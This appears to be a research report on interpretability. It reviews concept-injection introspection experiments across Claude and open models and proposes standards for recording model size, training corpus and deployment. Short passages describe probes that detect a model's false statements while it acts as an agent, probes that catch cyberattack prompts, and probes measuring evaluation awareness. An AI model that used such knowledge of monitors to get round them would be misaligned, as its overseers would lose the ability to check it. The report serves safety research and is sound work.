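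The 20% rate comes from the best of many settings, so it is probably slightly higher than a new set of words would give. The rate also depends on the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. He also injected the vectors during unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and this did not make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable.

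### A null result in Llama 405B

In May 2026 an independent researcher tried to repeat the experiment on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, the largest Llama model with public weights. The researcher injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at layer 84 of 126, about the same relative depth that had worked in Claude. Each concept was tested at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, with 20 trials of each combination. None of these 400 trials met all four criteria, and 80 trials without an injection produced no false positives.

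Weak injections left the text coherent but without the concept, while strong ones made the model repeat the concept amid nonsense. The researcher tested strengths around the transition in finer steps and also tried layers 70, 90 and 100, but found no successes.

The researcher acknowledged several limits. They used weights rounded to 8 bits to fit the model on affordable hardware, and the rounding may have disturbed the activations. They also tested only two concepts and did not use Anthropic's injection software.

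The 400 trials are weaker evidence than they appear because they tested so few concepts. If a model always detected a fifth of all concepts and never detected the rest, its overall success rate would be 20%, but two concepts picked at random would both fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), however many trials were run on each. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found differences this large in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where Gemma 3 27B detected "trees" 97% of the time and "monuments" never. Lindsey's 20% came from 50 words that included neither "love" nor "all caps", and "all caps" came from an example he had picked by hand.

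### The same model at other layers

Two months earlier, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, had reported positive results from the same Llama model. They injected 821 concepts, including Lindsey's 50, at eight layers from 20 to 90. At layer 30, the model reported an injection in 31.7% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. Detection was lowest at layer 70 (4.3%), and correct naming was lowest at layer 80 (0.7%). The model gave no false positives in 50 trials without an injection.

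The null experiment therefore tested the part of the network where the effect is weakest. If the true success rate there were 0.7%, 400 independent trials would produce no successes about 6% of the time, and the chance is higher with only two concepts. Lederman and Mahowald also excluded incoherent answers from their rates and told the grader to accept related concepts, so their 0.7% would probably be lower under Lindsey's criteria. The choice of layer could therefore explain most of the null result. A strict test at layer 30 with Lindsey's 50 words would be a much better replication.

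The researcher had assumed that the mechanism sits at the same relative depth in both models, which Trott calls positional correspondence. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, but only about a quarter of the way through Llama 405B. In Gemma 3 27B it was layer 37 of 62.

Lederman and Mahowald's positive results also call for some caution. At many layers, a steered model was just as likely to claim that someone had injected a thought into a *different* model, about which it had no evidence. Even at one of the better layers, their other model, Qwen3-235B, sometimes agreed under steering that it could feel its hands (29%) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16%). It reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect at those layers. In an earlier version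 of the paper, they took the gap between the model's reports about itself and about another model as evidence that it had direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this when they found that a longer prompt could produce much of the same gap.

### Scale or post-training?

The report of the null result offered three explanations for the difference between Claude and Llama. Opus might have many more than 405 billion parameters, Anthropic's post-training might do something that Meta's doesn't, or both might be true. The report leaned weakly towards the third. The difference now looks smaller, but Llama's 12.9% under lenient scoring may still be weaker than Claude's 20% under strict scoring.

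Separating these explanations would require two models that differ only in size or only in post-training. Claude and Llama differ in post-training, and outsiders don't know how they compare in size. Greater size could be the whole reason Opus 4 does better if it has 3 trillion parameters, but can't be the reason if it has 300 billion. Li's method of estimating parameter counts is too imprecise to tell these cases apart. Outsiders also don't know whether Opus is a mixture-of-experts model, in which case they would have to decide whether to compare total or active parameters.

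Anthropic could test how much size matters by giving the same post-training to models of several sizes. Lindsey's closest comparison varies the post-training on the same base model. He tested unreleased Claude variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals. Some of these gave many false positives, while variants of some older models did better than the released versions. Post-training therefore matters within Claude, but the comparison doesn't show how much size matters. Lindsey says it is unclear whether the differences among the post-trained models come from pretraining, post-training or both.

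Research on open models can address the narrower question of whether a model needs great size or Anthropic's own training to detect injections. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a snapshot after each stage of training. After the stage in which the model learned to imitate example answers, it reported injections 11.5 percentage points more often when there was no injection than when there was one. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. After DPO, the model reported injections 9.8 points more often when there was one than when there was none. The researchers then ran DPO on the earlier snapshot themselves and saw a similar change. So at least a weak form of the ability can appear in a model with 32 billion parameters that Anthropic did not train.

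Explicit training can produce the behaviour in even smaller models. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that correctly reported injected concepts after training on the task.

Training a small network to introspect shows what it can learn, but little about what emerges without such training. Among Qwen models, the personal project blog *introspection at scale* found a net detection rate of 41% with 14 billion parameters and 20% with 32 billion, even after leaving out trials in which the larger model refused to take part. Two models are limited evidence, but the result counts against a simple rule that larger models introspect better.

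### How a softer measure can find a signal

A model can meet some of the requirements of Lindsey's test and still fail it. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B detected concepts injected at a low strength in 10.8% of trials, and both detected and correctly named them in 4.6%. After they removed the direction in the model's activations responsible for refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and detection with correct naming to 24.1%, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3%.

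They also traced part of the mechanism. Features they call *gates* promote the answer "no" by default. Many earlier features respond to unusual activations by suppressing the gates, and the model reports an injection only if they suppress the gates enough. An injection can therefore leave clear traces inside a model that still answers "no".

Reading the model's probabilities can reveal a signal that its sampled answers hide. If *d* is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and we ignore all other answers, then

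*P*(yes) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ).

If an injection raises *d* from −8 to −4, the probability of "yes" goes from 0.03% to 1.8%. A sample of 20 answers will then contain only denials about 70% of the time, even though measuring *d* would show a large shift on every trial.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would answer "yes" when asked about an injection. They steered the model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking the question, so it could not be reacting to continued steering. With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Adding a document that explained how a model could access its earlier internal states raised these figures to 0.8% and 39.9%.

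The researchers also used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The signal was strongest around layers 58 to 62 of 64 and fell sharply in the final two or three. The physicist Victor Godet likewise suspects that models have more trouble verbalising the signal than detecting it. In his test, a small model had to identify which of several sentences contained the injection, so it never had to report an injected thought. He was surprised by how well this worked.

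| Study | Model | What counts | Result | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | All four criteria | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Attempt of May 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | All four criteria | 0 of 400 | 0 of 80 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Detection and a correct or related concept, coherent answers only | 12.9% at the best layer | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Detection and the correct concept | 4.6%, or 24.1% without the refusal direction | 0%, or 7.3% |
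| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probability of "yes" | 39.9% with the document | 0.8% |

### What else could change the answer

A softer measure can also pick up effects unrelated to introspection. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post covering 14 open models, reports that injection also shifts the balance between "yes" and "no" on questions such as whether the Earth is flat. On average, the shift was no larger for the question about injected thoughts, though individual models differed widely in both directions. The post attributes the shift to injection making a model less certain of whatever it would have answered, which pulls *d* towards zero.

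If so, a control that only counts "yes" answers could miss the effect. Suppose injection halves *d* on every question. On the question about the flat Earth, *d* might go from −12 to −6, and the probability of "yes" would still be only 0.2%. On the question about the injected thought, *d* might go from −3 to −1.5, and the probability of "yes" would rise from 5% to 18%.

This can't fully explain Gemma's 97% detection rate for "trees", because pulling *d* towards zero can't make "yes" more likely than "no". Lederman and Mahowald also found that on unrelated questions, injection mostly made "yes" less likely relative to "no" in Llama 405B and Qwen3-235B. The two analyses used different questions and concepts, which may explain why they disagree.

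The studies agree more about how models name the injected concept. Another test in the post asked each model about one concept while injecting either that concept or an unrelated one. No model said "yes" significantly more often when the concepts matched. The post treats this as evidence against introspection, but Lederman and Mahowald's account also predicts it, since they argue that models detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering before the model began its answer, it detected injections about as often but mentioned the right concept much less, especially for injections at later layers.

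The model therefore seems to say the right word largely because the steering continues. Lindsey's criteria require the model to name the concept, so they may partly measure how strongly the vector pushes it to say a particular word. A model that detects injections well could still score poorly.

### Other reading tools in Claude and in open models

One forum commenter in 2026 had the impression that three newer tools for reading a model's internal states (the J-lens, natural language autoencoders and introspection adapters) give much cleaner results in Claude than in open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The commenter gave no measurements, and the introspection experiments show that such an impression could easily arise even if model size had no effect.

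Settings are one reason results differ between models. Lederman and Mahowald used strengths of 3.5 to 6 for Qwen3-235B but needed 7 to 10 for Llama 405B, and the null result shows that an attempt can fail when it reuses a layer position from Claude. A tool that a developer has tuned on its own model may look worse on other models until someone retunes it.

Open models of about the same size can also differ greatly. With the document about introspection in the prompt, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 88.6% in Qwen2.5-72B and 37.9% in Llama-3.3-70B, where chance is 50%. Without the document, the Llama model reached 75.2%. Someone who compared Claude with only one of these models could conclude that the ability carries over well to 70 billion parameters or that it disappears, depending on which model they chose. Testing each tool at several sizes within one open family, with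 separate tuning at each size, would be a fairer check of the commenter's impression.

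## How to record the model size, training corpus and deployment behind a result

The independent researcher who got a null result in Llama 405B reported the layers, injection strengths, concepts and rounding of the weights, so readers could compare the result with Lederman and Mahowald's findings. If the researcher had reported only that Llama doesn't introspect, the disagreement would have remained unexplained.

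Interpretability researchers have no agreed list of details to report. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field has grown without widely enforced standards for checking experiments. It describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare.

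### The model

A record starts with the model's exact name and checkpoint because one name can cover several sets of weights, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Moonshot AI's web page *Kimi K2* announces a later set of that model's weights, labelled 0905, that is better at coding tasks and accepts longer inputs. A paper that names only "Kimi K2" could mean either set. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5 with an identifier that includes the date 7 August 2025, but its identifiers for GPT-5.1 and Kimi K3 have no date. If a model has no dated name, researchers should give the days on which they used it. For downloadable weights, the version identifier of the files is better than the dates of use.

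For mixture-of-experts models, the record needs both total and active parameter counts. Rounding these counts matters little. For example, the model card for Kimi K2 Thinking gives round figures, while the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 1.04 trillion total and 32.6 billion active parameters for the design both models share.

Whether a parameter count includes embeddings matters more for small models. The embedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and many models have a second matrix of the same size that converts the final activations into logits. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both purposes, while the Pythia models have two.

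| Model | All parameters | Without embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 85 million |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 19 million |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 85 million |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2.5 billion |

GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are the same size if embeddings are excluded. EleutherAI originally named its models by a different count, so Pythia-70M used to be Pythia-19M. Counting embeddings or leaving them out also affects fitted trends. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-2.8B, size grows 39-fold with embeddings and 133-fold without them, so the same measurements give a different slope depending on the count used. In Kimi K2 Thinking, each embedding matrix would have about 1.1 billion weights, roughly 0.1% of the total.

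A layer number is hard to interpret without the total number of layers, since layer 20 is near the end of some models and a third of the way through others. Width, the length of the residual stream vector, lets readers check other figures. Kimi K2 Thinking has a width of 7,168, so storing one vector for each of 3 billion tokens at 16 bits per number takes 43 terabytes. Goodfire's figure of 33 terabytes after compression is consistent with that.

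Attention type belongs in the record because removing one component can disable several heads in some designs and only one in others. Kimi K2 uses multi-head latent attention (MLA), which stores keys and values in compressed form. Its developers couldn't apply a common method for stabilising training because MLA doesn't compute the full key matrices when the model is running. An interpretability method that reads or edits keys may need changes for the same reason.

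Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking with 4-bit weights in its experts, and Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the model's total size as about 594 gigabytes, which works out at 4.6 bits per parameter. Researchers can convert the weights to 8 or 16 bits, but this does not restore the detail lost in rounding. The record should give both the precision the developer published and the precision the researchers used, because rounding can be another possible explanation for a null result, as the Llama 405B test shows.

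### The training corpus

The record should name the corpus and give the number of tokens the model saw during training, which can differ from the size of the corpus. EleutherAI trained one set of Pythia models on a text collection called the Pile and another on a version with duplicates removed. Both sets saw about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated version contains about 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it roughly one and a half times.

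A token count also doesn't show what the tokens were. Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens cover web text, code, mathematics and general knowledge, and some are rewritten versions of other texts. In an experiment with an early checkpoint, Moonshot AI's researchers found that ten passes over the original text gave 23.8% accuracy on a test of factual questions, while one pass over ten rewritten versions of the same material gave 28.9%. The number of tokens was presumably similar in both cases.

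Others can run some checks only if the training corpus is public. Bayat Makou and colleagues could sort words by their frequency in Pythia's training data because that data was available. Nobody outside Moonshot AI can do this for Kimi K2, even though its weights are public.

The post-training stage needs its own entry. Whether OLMo could detect injected concepts depended on the stage, so recording only "OLMo-3.1-32B" would leave it unclear which stage the result applies to.

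Trott's definition of a model instance includes its initial parameters, which depend on the random seed. Most developers release one trained model per size and no seed, but researchers can still report the seeds they chose themselves. Lan and colleagues cite evidence that SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds can learn different features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends that probing studies report whether their findings hold across seeds and data splits.

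### The study

Researchers should report each layer and component they examined and the exact point where they recorded activations. Goodfire recorded the residual stream just after the MLP's output was added to it, but its post doesn't give the layer number.

The record should also include the source, number and length of the inputs. The attention probes for Gemini detected most short attacks but few long ones, so describing them only as "tested on cyberattack prompts" would have been true but badly misleading. For an SAE or probe, the number of training tokens or labelled examples also matters, as Wu and Wei showed by comparing small and large sets of labels.

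### Deployment

A model may be released for research, offered to developers through an interface, sold as a mass product, or all of these. If the claim concerns a product, the record should list its tools, system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and context length. Moonshot AI warns that its chat website gives Kimi K2 Thinking fewer tools and fewer steps than the benchmark tests did, so users may not see the published performance.

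Hosting companies also offer the same model under different conditions. Google Cloud lists the Moonshot AI model with a context length of 262,144 tokens. Featherless lists it at 8-bit precision, apparently with a context limit of 32,768. SiliconFlow also lists it at 8 bits, with a context length of 262,000. An experiment on the 4-bit weights therefore doesn't quite test the model that Featherless and SiliconFlow customers use.

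The remaining entries are whether the researchers studied the same weights that users have, and the dates of the model and the study. Without a date, a claim about "current models" becomes unclear within months.

### What to write when a fact is missing

An empty field is ambiguous because the author may have forgotten to fill it in. "Undisclosed" should mean that the developer has not published the fact, and "not reported" should mean that the researchers could have given it but didn't. For example, the news article *Kimi K2 Thinking Outperforms Proprietary Models with New Techniques* ends its summary of the model with an "Undisclosed" line covering training methods, datasets and the limit on output length.

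An outside estimate can follow the word "undisclosed" if it comes with a source and a range. Without the range, later papers may copy the middle figure as a fact. For a model that Li's method puts at 1 trillion parameters, the entry would be "undisclosed; 0.33 to 3 trillion (Li, 90% interval)". If the model had heavy safety training, the entry should add that the estimate is a lower bound.

Some entries depend on several linked sources, and the record should show how they connect. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't mention the training corpus. NVIDIA (2025) lists Kimi-K2-Base as the base model for Kimi K2 Thinking, and the technical report gives 15.5 trillion tokens as the base model's training data. Artificial Analysis noticed that the announcement of Kimi K2 Thinking mentioned only post-training. The entry should therefore read "15.5 trillion for the base model; later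 training undisclosed".

Product names are an unreliable guide to model size. According to figures from NVIDIA (2026), Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking are the same size, but Kimi K3 is nearly three times as large. Labels such as "Opus" and "mini" suggest a model's relative size within one company's range, but not its parameter count. A name such as Qwen3-32B includes the developer's own figure, although the Pythia models show that readers may still need to check how the developer counted.

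### Three completed records

The records below cover the GPT-2 small circuit, Goodfire's SAE and Lindsey's introspection result. An asterisk marks the minimum fields.

| Field | GPT-2 small circuit | Kimi K2 Thinking SAE | Claude introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and checkpoint* | GPT-2 small, OpenAI's public release | Kimi K2 Thinking; file version not reported | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for the best results |
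| Total parameters* | 124 million | 1.04 trillion | Undisclosed |
| Active parameters* | 124 million | 32.6 billion | Undisclosed |
| Embeddings | Included; 85 million parameters without them | About 1.1 billion per matrix | Undisclosed |
| Layers and width | 12 and 768 | 61 and 7,168 | Undisclosed |
| Attention | Standard, 12 heads per layer | MLA, 64 heads per layer | Undisclosed |
| Precision* | 32-bit in the public files | 4-bit experts in the public files; precision in the study not reported | Undisclosed |
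| Corpus | Web pages linked from Reddit; not public | Web text, code, mathematics, knowledge; not public | Not public |
| Tokens seen | Undisclosed; one pass is roughly 10 billion, estimated from 40 gigabytes of text | 15.5 trillion for the base model; later training undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Post-training* | None | Reasoning and tool use | Assistant training; Lindsey also tested base models and unreleased variants |
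| Model's seed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Layers and components* | All 144 attention heads | Residual stream after one layer; number not reported | Residual stream, one layer at a time; best about two thirds of the way through |
| Inputs* | Single sentences from 15 templates; 100,000 for the accuracy figure | 3 billion tokens; source and length not reported | 50 injected words in short conversations; 100 trials without injection |
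| Tokens used to train an SAE or probe* | Not applicable | Up to 3 billion | Not applicable |
| Deployment | Research release | App, developer interface and public weights | App and developer interface |
| Tools, system prompt and context | No tools or system prompt; 1,024 tokens | Tools, a one-line recommended prompt; 256,000 tokens | Tools and a system prompt in the app; 200,000 tokens |
| Same weights as users have?* | Yes | Public weights, though some hosts change the precision | Released versions, which outsiders can't verify |
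| Dates* | Model 2019, study 2022 | Model November 2025, post undated | Models 2025, study 2025 and 2026 |

The records have different gaps. The gaps for GPT-2 small are mostly training details, which only OpenAI could supply. The Claude record lacks nearly everything about the model, but the account of the experiment is detailed enough that others have repeated it on open models. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the developer published almost everything about the architecture, but Goodfire left out the layer, the source of the text, and the SAE's feature count and accuracy.

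Those omissions make Goodfire's result, the only one of the three on a trillion-parameter open model, harder to reproduce than it needs to be. Anyone who wants to compare a new SAE with Goodfire's must guess which of 61 layers to use. The omissions would also be the easiest to correct, since Goodfire could add the missing details in a paragraph without revealing anything about another company's model.

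A developer can withhold a model's size and still report something useful, as the Claude record shows. Lindsey gives a relative position, "two thirds of the way through", without the number of layers, so other researchers could try the same position in open models.

### One ratio from the Kimi record

Goodfire's sample of activations was a tiny fraction of the text on which Moonshot AI trained the base model:

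3 billion / 15.5 trillion = 0.019%,

or about one token for every 5,200. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a network that had seen 100 billion tokens, which is 8%. Relative to pre-training, the Kimi sample was about 400 times smaller.

This doesn't make the Kimi SAE 400 times worse, because an SAE needs enough examples of each feature, whatever share of the corpus they represent. If a feature is active once in every million tokens, 3 billion tokens contain about 3,000 examples of it, which may be plenty. A feature that is active once in every billion tokens would appear about three times in the sample but 15,500 times during pre-training, so the model could have learned it well while the SAE had almost no chance to. These figures assume that both sets of text have the same mix of subjects, which readers can't check because Goodfire doesn't report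 the source of its text.

The same calculation is impossible for GPT-4 because OpenAI has not published how many tokens it used to pre-train the model, although Gao and colleagues reported using 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE.

### What existing documents require

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed short standard documents for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card includes the developer, version, date, intended uses, test results and training data. The proposal focuses on how performance differs between groups of people and does not require a parameter count. In practice, model cards have moved towards describing architecture and benchmark results. For example, the card for Kimi K2 Thinking has a detailed table of the architecture and pages of benchmark scores, but no information about training data.

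*Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes a document for datasets similar to the model card for models. Its questions cover a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and maintenance. A complete datasheet would fill most of the corpus fields, but it has no field for how many times a particular model trained on the data. Datasheets and model cards are voluntary unless a publisher or conference requires them.

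The Pythia suite's documentation comes closest to the full record. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published parameter counts with and without embeddings, training settings, intermediate checkpoints and a way to reconstruct the order of the training data. With this information, Trott could compare 36 models at 16 points in training and run them all on a 2022 Mac laptop. EleutherAI designed the suite for research, so it had no commercial reason to withhold information.

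The EU AI Act's *Annex XI*, as reproduced on the compliance firm Prighter's website, requires providers of general-purpose models to record details including the release date, methods of distribution, architecture and number of parameters, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". This information doesn't go to the public. Providers must give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request, with some exceptions for open-source models, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. A related annex, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex 12*, requires providers to give the architecture and parameter count to companies that build the model into their own systems. So a regulator or a business customer may be able to learn a model's size when an interpretability researcher can't. The Act also requires a public summary of training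 content, but this does not include the model's size.

The law also leaves out most of the models used in circuit research. The European Commission cites a recital that treats a model as general-purpose if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. GPT-2 small has about an eighth of that number of parameters.

Conference checklists apply to interpretability papers. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) includes one whose wording matches that of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Authors must make their results reproducible or verifiable in some way, such as by releasing a checkpoint, giving access to a hosted model or providing detailed instructions. According to the checklist, reviewers will look unfavorably on papers whose experiments don't meet this requirement. But authors can meet it without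 giving the model's size, the layer or the deployed version. The checklist for conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics includes a question about the number of parameters but not about the components examined.

| Document | Who can read it | Model size | Training corpus | Details of an interpretability study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Public, if published | Not required, but common | Requested, often missing | No |
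| Datasheet | Public, if published | No | Yes | No |
| Pythia documentation | Public | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annex XI | EU and national authorities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annex XII | Companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| NeurIPS-style checklist | Public, with the paper | Only if needed to reproduce the result | Only if needed to reproduce the result | In general terms |

Some proposals address interpretability directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* asks researchers to compare a probe with one trained on random labels. A probe with 90% accuracy on the real labels and 85% on random ones has a *selectivity* of only 5 percentage points, so most of its success may come from the probe itself. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that runs experiments and fills in yes-or-no checklists on coherence, reproducibility and generalizability. In one sample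 report on indirect object identification, the evaluator gave a failing mark on whether the conclusion matched the results. No conference or regulator is known to enforce these proposals.

### Keeping the record short

Eighteen fields are a lot for a workshop paper, and researchers may reasonably object that filling in forms takes time from experiments. A long form can also encourage people to copy entries without checking them. Lan and colleagues propose that guidelines set only minimal requirements and leave the rest flexible. They cite a precedent from biology, MIAME, which specifies the minimum researchers must report about microarray experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them.

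For the record here, the minimum should mainly consist of what other people can't look up. Anyone with the exact name of an open model can find its width and attention type. Only the researchers know which layer they examined, which texts they used and at what precision they ran the model. Parameter counts and dates are easy to find for open models, but they belong in the minimum because readers need them to see how far a claim goes beyond the demonstration. For Wang and colleagues' circuit, the minimum fits into two sentences:

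> The model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, including embeddings, uses 32-bit weights, and had no post-training. The 2022 study covered all 144 attention heads, using single sentences from 15 templates.

This would take a few minutes to write. The remaining fields are worth filling in when someone wants to apply the result to another model, and that person can do some of the work.

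Lan and colleagues also answer the objection that the field is too young for standards. They argue that early attempts will reveal where researchers disagree, and that organising the research will be harder once there is much more of it. This is persuasive for recording facts such as a model's parameter count, which will stay relevant when methods change, but less so for rules about which methods to use. A standard requiring SAEs in 2024 might have held back the return to single neurons.

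A complete record doesn't make a result correct. In a hypothetical audit that Lan and colleagues describe, a study claims to have found the components a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors obtain the checkpoint, tokenizer, seeds, hardware details and code, and reproduce the main effect. They still reject the conclusion, because the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they compare the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several of the supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. *Position* (2026), which audits ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues, argues that researchers should also state the assumptions behind their causal claims. These assumptions need to be argued for, so they need a paragraph in the paper more than another field in the record.

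## When a result may be extended to a frontier system and when it must be flagged as uncertain

A complete record shows which model the researchers studied, but anyone citing the result for another model still has to decide what to say about that model. The field has no agreed rule for this. This report bases the procedure below on the evidence about circuits, neurons, trends and commercial models, and no journal, conference or regulator is known to use it.

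### Five questions to ask before extending a result

1. *Which claim is it?* It may be that a method can be run on the larger model, that the same mechanism exists there, that the method is as accurate there, or that the system is safer or better understood. If a sentence makes two of these claims, split it.
2. *How do the two records differ?* List every field in which the demonstration and the target system differ, and every field that is undisclosed for the target.
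3. *Which of those differences would change the result?* Comparative process tracing helps here. Write down the steps of the mechanism or method, and look for a step that one of the differences would affect. For a probe that averages over all tokens, the length of the input matters a great deal.
4. *How close is the evidence to the target?* The best evidence is a direct test on the target. After that come tests on models either side of it in size, then a fitted trend, then an analogy.
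5. *Does the wording match the evidence?* Use the cautious verb that the grade calls for, and name the models that the researchers tested.

### Four grades of support

| Grade | Evidence | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct test | Researchers tested the target's own weights on similar inputs | "In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento." |
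| Either side | Researchers tested both smaller and larger models | "Probes of this type detected prompted lies in smaller and larger open models, so they probably do so in this one, but we have not measured their accuracy here." |
| Fitted trend | Researchers fitted a curve to other sizes and extended it | "A curve fitted to seven Qwen2.5 models predicts an error of 0.03 (rough 95% interval 0.02 to 0.05) at a trillion parameters, if the trend continues beyond 72 billion." |
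| Analogy | Researchers tested only models that resemble the target in some way | "GPT-2 small uses name mover heads to choose between two names. Larger models may do something similar, but this is a hypothesis." |

Only a direct test of the target system justifies making a claim about it without flagging the claim as uncertain. Tests on both smaller and larger models justify "probably", though even that inference can be wrong. In Manek's measurements of evaluation awareness in Qwen2.5, the best probe scored 0.792 at 3 billion parameters and 0.754 at 14 billion. Someone who had tested only those two models would have expected about 0.77 at 7 billion, but the actual score was 0.690. Tests on both sides are also rarely possible for the strongest systems, because few models are larger and the developers of these systems don't publish their sizes.

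A trend needs a prediction interval to support a claim about a frontier system. If it has none, as with the power law for evaluation awareness, it is safer to treat the claim as an analogy.

The grades measure the distance between the evidence and the target, not the quality of the study. A careless experiment on the frontier model still counts as a direct test, even though an excellent study of GPT-2 small counts only as an analogy. A sentence based on a direct test should therefore also give the error rate and the number of trials.

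The same study can also deserve different grades for different uses. For example, the attention probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash caught most short attacks and missed most long ones. The short-prompt result was a direct test of the model on short prompts, but only an analogy for long ones. A claim's wording should match the weakest of its grades for the model, the inputs and the deployment. A claim that a product is safer should carry an explicit warning unless that product was tested directly.

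### What one success or one failure shows

A single failure on a small network refutes the claim that a method works on every network. It doesn't show that the method fails on large networks, because a small model may lack the ability under study. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, for example, answered multiple-choice questions at about chance level.

Some methods also become less fragile in larger models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and used them to monitor nine open models acting as agents. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. The probes use the model's reaction to a follow-up question about its conduct. The choice of question changed the AUROC by up to 0.33 on a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on models of the same family with 9 billion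 or more. A researcher who tried one badly chosen question on the smallest model might have abandoned a method that works well on the largest.

A success on a small model shows that the method *can* work. How little it says about other models is easy to calculate. Suppose researchers pick *n* models at random from some population and the method works on all of them. The highest failure rate in that population that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

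1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a result holds in all n models tested, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of models where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For one model the limit is 95%, so a single success rules out almost nothing. For 12 models it is 22%. But models in one family tend to succeed or fail together, so 12 models from three families may tell us little more than three independent models would, and the limit for three is 63%. The formula also assumes that the target model belongs to the population the researchers sampled, and a frontier model usually doesn't.

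A failure in a small model is more informative about large models if its cause gets worse with size. One of the circuit search methods that Bayat Makou and colleagues tried did steadily worse as Pythia models grew. That trend, unlike a single failure in Pythia-70M, is a reason to expect problems in larger models.

### Worked case: function-vector heads up to 7 billion parameters

A writer who says that Kimi K2 Thinking learns tasks from examples in its prompt through function-vector (FV) heads makes two claims, that the heads exist in the model and that they account for most of the ability. Yin and Steinhardt found evidence for both in 12 models.

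| Field | Models studied | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 million to 7 billion | 1.04 trillion, 32.6 billion active |
| Architecture | No experts, standard attention | 384 experts, compressed keys and values |
| Post-training | None | Reasoning and tool use |
| Inputs | Ten examples and one question | Up to 256,000 tokens, with tools |

The mechanism has two main steps. The FV heads write an encoding of the task into the residual stream, and later layers apply it to the new question. Yin and Steinhardt tested the second step by adding the encoding a third of the way through the network while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers. In every model tested except Pythia-2.8B, this restored the accuracy that the model had with proper examples.

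The compressed keys and values probably matter little for the test, since each head still produces an output that researchers can average. Post-training is a more serious difference. A reasoning model can write "the task is to translate into French" before it answers, and the answer may then depend more on that sentence than on the FV heads.

Size may not be the main concern either. Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B have the same number of layers and heads, and their heads have the same width, but Llama 2 had very low FV scores. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that other differences in architecture are the cause. Removing Llama 2's FV heads still did more harm than removing its induction heads, but the strength of the mechanism varies between models of nearly equal size. Across all 12 models, FV scores showed no clear trend with size.

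So the evidence doesn't include a direct test or any larger model. The gap between removing FV heads and removing induction heads widened with size, but Yin and Steinhardt fitted no curve to it. They cite earlier work by Bansal and colleagues on a 66-billion-parameter model, which concerned induction heads and did not control for the overlap with FV heads. Both claims about Kimi K2 Thinking are therefore analogies. The claim that the heads exist is the safer of the two, because it doesn't depend on their share of the work staying the same. A suitable wording would be:

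In 12 base models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads harmed learning from examples in the prompt more than removing induction heads did. The study included no mixture-of-experts or post-trained models. Kimi K2 Thinking, which is both, may have similar heads, but how much it relies on them is unknown.

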